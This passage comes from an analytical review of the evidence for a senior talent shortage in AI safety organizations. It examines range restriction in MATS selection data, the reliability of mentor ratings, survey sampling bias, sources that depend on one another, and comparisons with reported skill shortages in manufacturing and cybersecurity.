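The percentages in the last column probably overstate how well applications predict the ratings, because each is based on only 55 to 67 fellows. With so few people, some features will match the ratings by luck. Seven features unrelated to performance would still explain, on average, about 13% of the variation among 55 fellows, and four would explain about 7% among 57. The 8% for the first cohort could therefore be entirely due to chance. MATS concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

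Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, which hides some of the test's predictive power. Suppose nobody who scores below 30 on a test can do the work, and nearly everyone who scores above 70 can. A program that admits only people who score above 70 will find almost no relationship between scores and performance among its fellows, even though the test kept out many people who would have failed. Psychologists call this problem range restriction.

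MATS probably admitted weak programmers for some other strength, such as a good knowledge of AI safety, so they may have done as well as strong programmers with otherwise ordinary applications. This could also explain why fellows with higher coding scores got somewhat lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts. MATS considers the lack of correlation robust because it appeared three times, but all three comparisons leave out the rejected applicants.

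How well a score seems to predict success depends heavily on who is being compared. In summer 2026, MATS used a composite score to decide which applicants for empirical research reached the mentors. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the score's AUC for predicting whether any mentor group would rank an applicant was 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants on that track, but 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors. The first figure is too high because most applicants with low scores never reached the mentors and so could not be ranked. The second excludes most of the people the score had removed.

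Anthropic and OpenAI gave some applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering, which provided an outside check on the composite score. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and the test results. But just 87 people completed the test, and all of them had already passed several stages.

Range restriction is a weaker explanation for scores' failure to predict outcomes when a program admits most of its applicants. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes a university effective altruism group whose scores for applicants did not predict how engaged they later became. In some rounds the group interviewed around 40 people and admitted about 15, but in two spring rounds it interviewed 22 and admitted most of them.

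Researchers in other fields have tried to correct for the missing applicants statistically. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that these corrections were often too large. They conclude that selection methods are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. So MATS's application data may be somewhat better than the table suggests, but they aren't necessarily good.

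### Are mentors' ratings a good measure?

Mentors can misjudge people too. They score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. This may be because fellows who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others, or because of the halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by one quality gives high marks for everything.

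MATS had other reviewers score the research plans that fellows wrote during the program, and these scores barely agreed with the mentors' ratings. The correlation was 0.23 in the first of three cohorts, 0.11 in the second and 0.06 in the third, according to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*. The plan scores also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published anything. If people who assess fellows during the program can't agree on who did well, a low correlation between applications and ratings may partly reflect bad ratings.

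Mentors' ratings are also a poor guide to whether applicants have improved over the years. MATS has said that its fellows' technical ability has risen, but its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* shows average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts. Mentors may rate fellows relative to one another, which would keep the average the same even if the fellows improved.

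All these data are about people in a research training program. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for team leads or research directors, whose work takes longer to judge.

### Eight capable people among 350 rejections

Even a fairly good screen can reject many capable people. Suppose 400 people apply for a job that 20 of them could do. If the first screen passes 60% of those 20 and 10% of the rest, it rejects 8 people who could do the job.

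| | Could do the job | Could not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Rejected | 8 | 342 | 350 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The employer interviews 50 people, finds that about three out of four can't do the job, and concludes that good candidates are rare. This is correct, since only one applicant in 20 was capable. But the employer has also rejected 40% of the capable applicants. It is unlikely to notice, because only about one in 44 of the rejected applicants was capable.

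With one job to fill, these eight false rejections do the employer little harm, because 12 capable people are still in the running. The same screen does much more damage when capable applicants are scarce. If a search for a research director attracts only one person who could do the job, there is a 40% chance that the screen rejects that person and the search fails. If the screen's mistakes are independent, the chance of losing every capable applicant is 16% when there are two and about 1% when there are five.

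An employer could use the same screen for junior and senior jobs, fill all the junior ones, and leave some senior ones open even though a suitable person had applied. To the employer, this would look just like a senior talent gap. It would partly be one, because one or two capable applicants is a small supply. But better screening would fill some of those jobs without bringing anyone new into the field.

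The effect on candidates depends on whether employers make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers each reject 40% of capable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a capable person who applies to all five has a 1% chance of being rejected every time. If all five reject people for the same reason, such as having worked only outside AI safety, the chance is still 40%.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek argues that fellowships probably lose many promising people for fairly random reasons. Similar programs, such as Astra and MATS, may have different criteria, so someone rejected by one could suit the other. Zurek suggests that each program invite applicants the others narrowly rejected straight to its second stage of selection.

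The 60% and 10% in the example are invented, and no AI safety employer seems to have published the real figures for its own screen. An employer could estimate them by giving the work test to a small random sample of the applicants it rejects at the first screen. If those applicants did almost as well as the ones who had passed, the screen would be doing little to identify stronger candidates.

### Whom did the surveys miss?

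None of the AI safety employer surveys reports using a random sample, and few give a response rate. MATS Research chose organizations based on its own understanding of the field. Other interviewers spoke to people they could reach, which tends to favor well-connected organizations.

Survey results can be badly off if employers with hiring problems are more willing to answer. Suppose 30 out of 100 organizations have trouble hiring senior people. If 60% of those answer a survey and only 20% of the others do, the survey gets 18 answers from the first group and 14 from the second. The survey would put the share of employers with trouble at 56%, when the true figure is 30%. The error could also go the other way, because the leaders who most need help may be too busy to answer. Readers can't guess the direction of the error without response rates.

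*Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* (Weaver and Osterman, 2013) is an example of a more careful survey. The researchers phoned each site in a random sample of 2,700 US manufacturing sites to find out who should answer, then mailed the questionnaire. They received 903 usable replies, a response rate of about 36% after excluding ineligible sites and wrong addresses. They compared the sites that replied with those that did not, found that large sites had replied less often, and adjusted the results. AI safety is small enough that a survey could include every employer. The 80,000 Hours job board listed AI safety and security jobs from only 540 organizations in three years.

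Policy groups are the largest known omission. About a quarter of the postings on that board had a policy tag, but Zurek found almost no current public information on what policy organizations need. The most comprehensive public account Zurek found dated from 2023. A reader of the review added that discussions of talent usually concern people in the United States and Europe, where most of the fellowships and jobs are.

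The surveys also mostly let employers decide what "senior" meant. One employer might want an accountant with 15 years of experience, another a 26-year-old who can run experiments alone, and a third a manager for five team leads. All three could report that they can't find senior people, even though their shortages are different.

Weaver and Osterman avoided this problem by asking factory managers about particular tasks, such as whether workers had to read complex technical documents or use algebra. The questions covered just the workers most central to production. Only 7% of the sites needed anyone in these jobs to know calculus or other advanced mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with general complaints about a lack of skills. A survey of AI safety employers could likewise ask whether a new hire would have to choose research questions, and how many people they would supervise.

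Nobody seems to have asked the same AI safety employers the same questions twice. The two MATS studies come closest, but their interviewees and questions differed too much to show a trend. Repeating a survey would help even if its sample were biased. For example, according to *Skills Gaps* (Donovan, Stoll and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Congress, the National Federation of Independent Business has collected data from its members since 1974. Its members may complain about hiring more than other employers do, but as long as that tendency stays constant, a rise in complaints still suggests that hiring has become harder.

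### Agreement between sources that are not independent

The main publications on AI safety talent draw on one another, so several can reach the same conclusion from much the same evidence. Kidd, Julian Hazell and Neav Topaz all gave Zurek feedback on the 2026 review, which relies on posts by them or their organizations. Their comments probably caught some factual errors, but a reviewer is less likely to challenge the main sources if the people behind them help correct the review.

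The review also describes BlueDot's research as confirming MATS's finding that the field needs more senior researchers. Neither organization published a list of interviewees, but the field is so small that they may well have interviewed some of the same people, which would make BlueDot's research weaker support for the finding.

Suppose a survey is twice as likely to report a senior talent gap if one exists as if it doesn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a gap exists should be 67% confident after one such survey and 94% confident after four independent ones. If the last three merely repeat the first, confidence should stay at 67%. The real surveys fall between these two cases, since each adds some new interviews.

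Employers may also get their explanations from what they read. A founder who has seen several posts about the lack of senior people has a ready explanation for a failed search, even if the real cause was a low salary or a slow hiring process. An interviewer who writes down that explanation will think it is new evidence.

Hiring records are less prone to this problem. For example, Coefficient Giving repeatedly hired fewer grantmakers than it had planned, and that record does not depend on MATS's interviews. But such records come from very few employers, and one funder's experience is weak evidence about research groups.

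### Who gains from reporting a shortage?

Many of the publishers also offer a remedy for the shortage they describe. BlueDot reported that candidates lack context and recommended its own course. Staff of Kairos and Constellation wrote about a lack of generalists and announced a residency for them in the same post. MATS Research, which runs a training program for researchers, ended its 2025 report by inviting donations for its summer 2026 and later rounds.

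Interests like these can distort the evidence even if everyone is honest. A training program can teach skills, so it naturally asks employers which skills they want. It has less reason to ask whether a 30% higher salary would have filled the job. None of the employer surveys published answers to that question, so readers can't tell from them whether there are too few candidates overall or only too few at the current salary.

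Employers also have an interest in saying that good people are hard to find. They lose nothing by saying so, and it may bring in more applicants or persuade a funder to pay for training. Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that industry groups that want governments to spend more on training have a reason to blame a lack of skills, even when other explanations would fit just as well.

The publishers do have better access to employers than anyone else. A hiring manager is more likely to speak frankly to an organization that has sent good candidates before than to an outside researcher. Training programs such as MATS also suffer if they misread demand, because their graduates won't find work and employers will stop trusting their recommendations.

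Some of the findings also go against the publishers' interests, which makes them more credible. MATS Research reported that employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work, although MATS mainly trains people to carry out research. It also reported complaints that three-month fellowships are too short to show whether someone can work independently. Constellation runs a research fellowship, but its staff helped write the post arguing that an additional researcher now adds less than before.

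These programs know more about junior jobs than senior ones because they have to place their graduates. If MATS trains too many people to run experiments, it will find out within months, when they can't get hired. It doesn't usually place research directors, so if it overestimated the demand for them, it wouldn't discover the mistake from its own results.

### Reported shortages in other industries

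Employers in other industries have complained of skill shortages for decades, and economists have sometimes been able to check those complaints. In a 2011 survey by the US National Association of Manufacturers and the consulting firm Deloitte, 74% of manufacturers said that a lack of skilled production workers had significantly harmed their ability to expand or become more productive. The sponsors estimated that as many as 600,000 jobs were unfilled, when unemployment was around 9%.

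Weaver and Osterman ran their own survey about a year later. They counted a job as a long-term vacancy if it had been open for at least three months. They summarized the results in *Why Claims of Skills Shortages in Manufacturing Are Overblown*, which they wrote for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank.

| Survey | What manufacturers reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry survey, 2011 | A lack of skilled production workers had a significant negative impact | 74% |
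| Weaver and Osterman, 2012–13 | At least one long-term vacancy for core production workers | 24% |
| Weaver and Osterman, 2012–13 | Long-term vacancies in more than 5% of core production jobs | 16% |
| Weaver and Osterman, 2012–13 | A lack of skilled workers was a major obstacle to financial success | 16% |
| Weaver and Osterman, 2012–13 | Had at some time cut production because they couldn't fill a job | 15% |

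Some of the difference comes from the questions. A manufacturer could say that a lack of workers had done significant harm without considering it a major obstacle to financial success. But other evidence also suggested that there was no general shortage. The typical factory took four weeks to find someone and make an offer, and most people accepted. Wages for skilled production workers had not risen the way one would expect if employers were competing for these workers.

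AI safety employers' complaints warrant a smaller discount. Manufacturing lost a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, which left millions of trained workers looking for other work, and a community college graduate could learn most of the skills it needed. AI safety has no comparable pool of former research directors. Three months is also a short time to search for a leader, so a survey of AI safety organizations would need a higher threshold for senior jobs.

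The manufacturing study is more useful as a warning that demanding jobs are not always hard to fill. Factories that required more reading and mathematics had more long-term vacancies, but high-tech factories, which had some of the highest requirements, were less likely than others to have trouble filling jobs. Weaver and Osterman suspect that management and local conditions explain the difference. Similarly, two AI safety organizations looking for equally experienced team leads could get very different results because one pays more or recruits more widely.

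In *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* (2012), management professor Peter Cappelli put much of the blame on employers, arguing that many asked for too much, paid too little and expected new hires to need no training. AI safety organizations also want people who need little supervision, which MATS attributes to a lack of supervisors. If MATS is right, an organization that gains a supervisor should start to hire and train juniors. If the organization is just being choosy, it may keep looking for people who need no training.

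A booming labor market can also look like a skill shortage. Donovan and colleagues measure the fill rate, the number of people hired in a month divided by the number of jobs still open at month's end. Between 2010 and 2020 the rate fell in health care, where many jobs require specialized training, but it also fell in retail, where most do not. Unemployment had dropped from 9.8% to 3.5%, so employers everywhere were competing for fewer available workers. AI safety has grown quickly, which would leave many jobs open at every level even if suitable people were plentiful. A lower fill rate for senior jobs than for junior ones at the same organizations would be better evidence of a senior gap.

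None of this means employers are usually wrong. Donovan and colleagues found no clear sign of a skills mismatch across the US economy, but more agreement that some occupations, including cybersecurity and some kinds of teaching, have shortages. A claim that there is a shortage in one role, such as head of operations, is therefore more plausible than a claim that there is a shortage of "senior talent" in general.

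Even in cybersecurity, the reported shortage may overstate the number of unfilled jobs. ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity professionals, estimated that the world needed 9.5 million of them in 2023 and 10.2 million a year later, and that the gap between need and supply had grown by 19%. ASIS International reports that new job postings declined over the same period in many countries, including the United States. Organizations may need more protection than they are willing to pay for, and unfunded need doesn't create jobs. ISC2 also worried about a lack of entry points for newcomers, as people in AI safety do.

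Governments deciding which occupations are short of workers use several measures together. The Migration Advisory Committee reviewed 82 occupations for its *Temporary Shortage List*, a July 2026 report to the British government on which jobs to open to migrants. The committee considered wage growth, vacancies, hours worked and evidence from employers, and regarded none of them as decisive alone. It also warned that a shortage can be local, temporary or confined to a few job titles.

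AI safety has plenty of evidence from employers, a little on pay and vacancies, and apparently none on hours worked. Organizations could easily collect data on hours. If they can't find enough team leads, their current leads would probably be working longer hours or supervising more people than a year ago.
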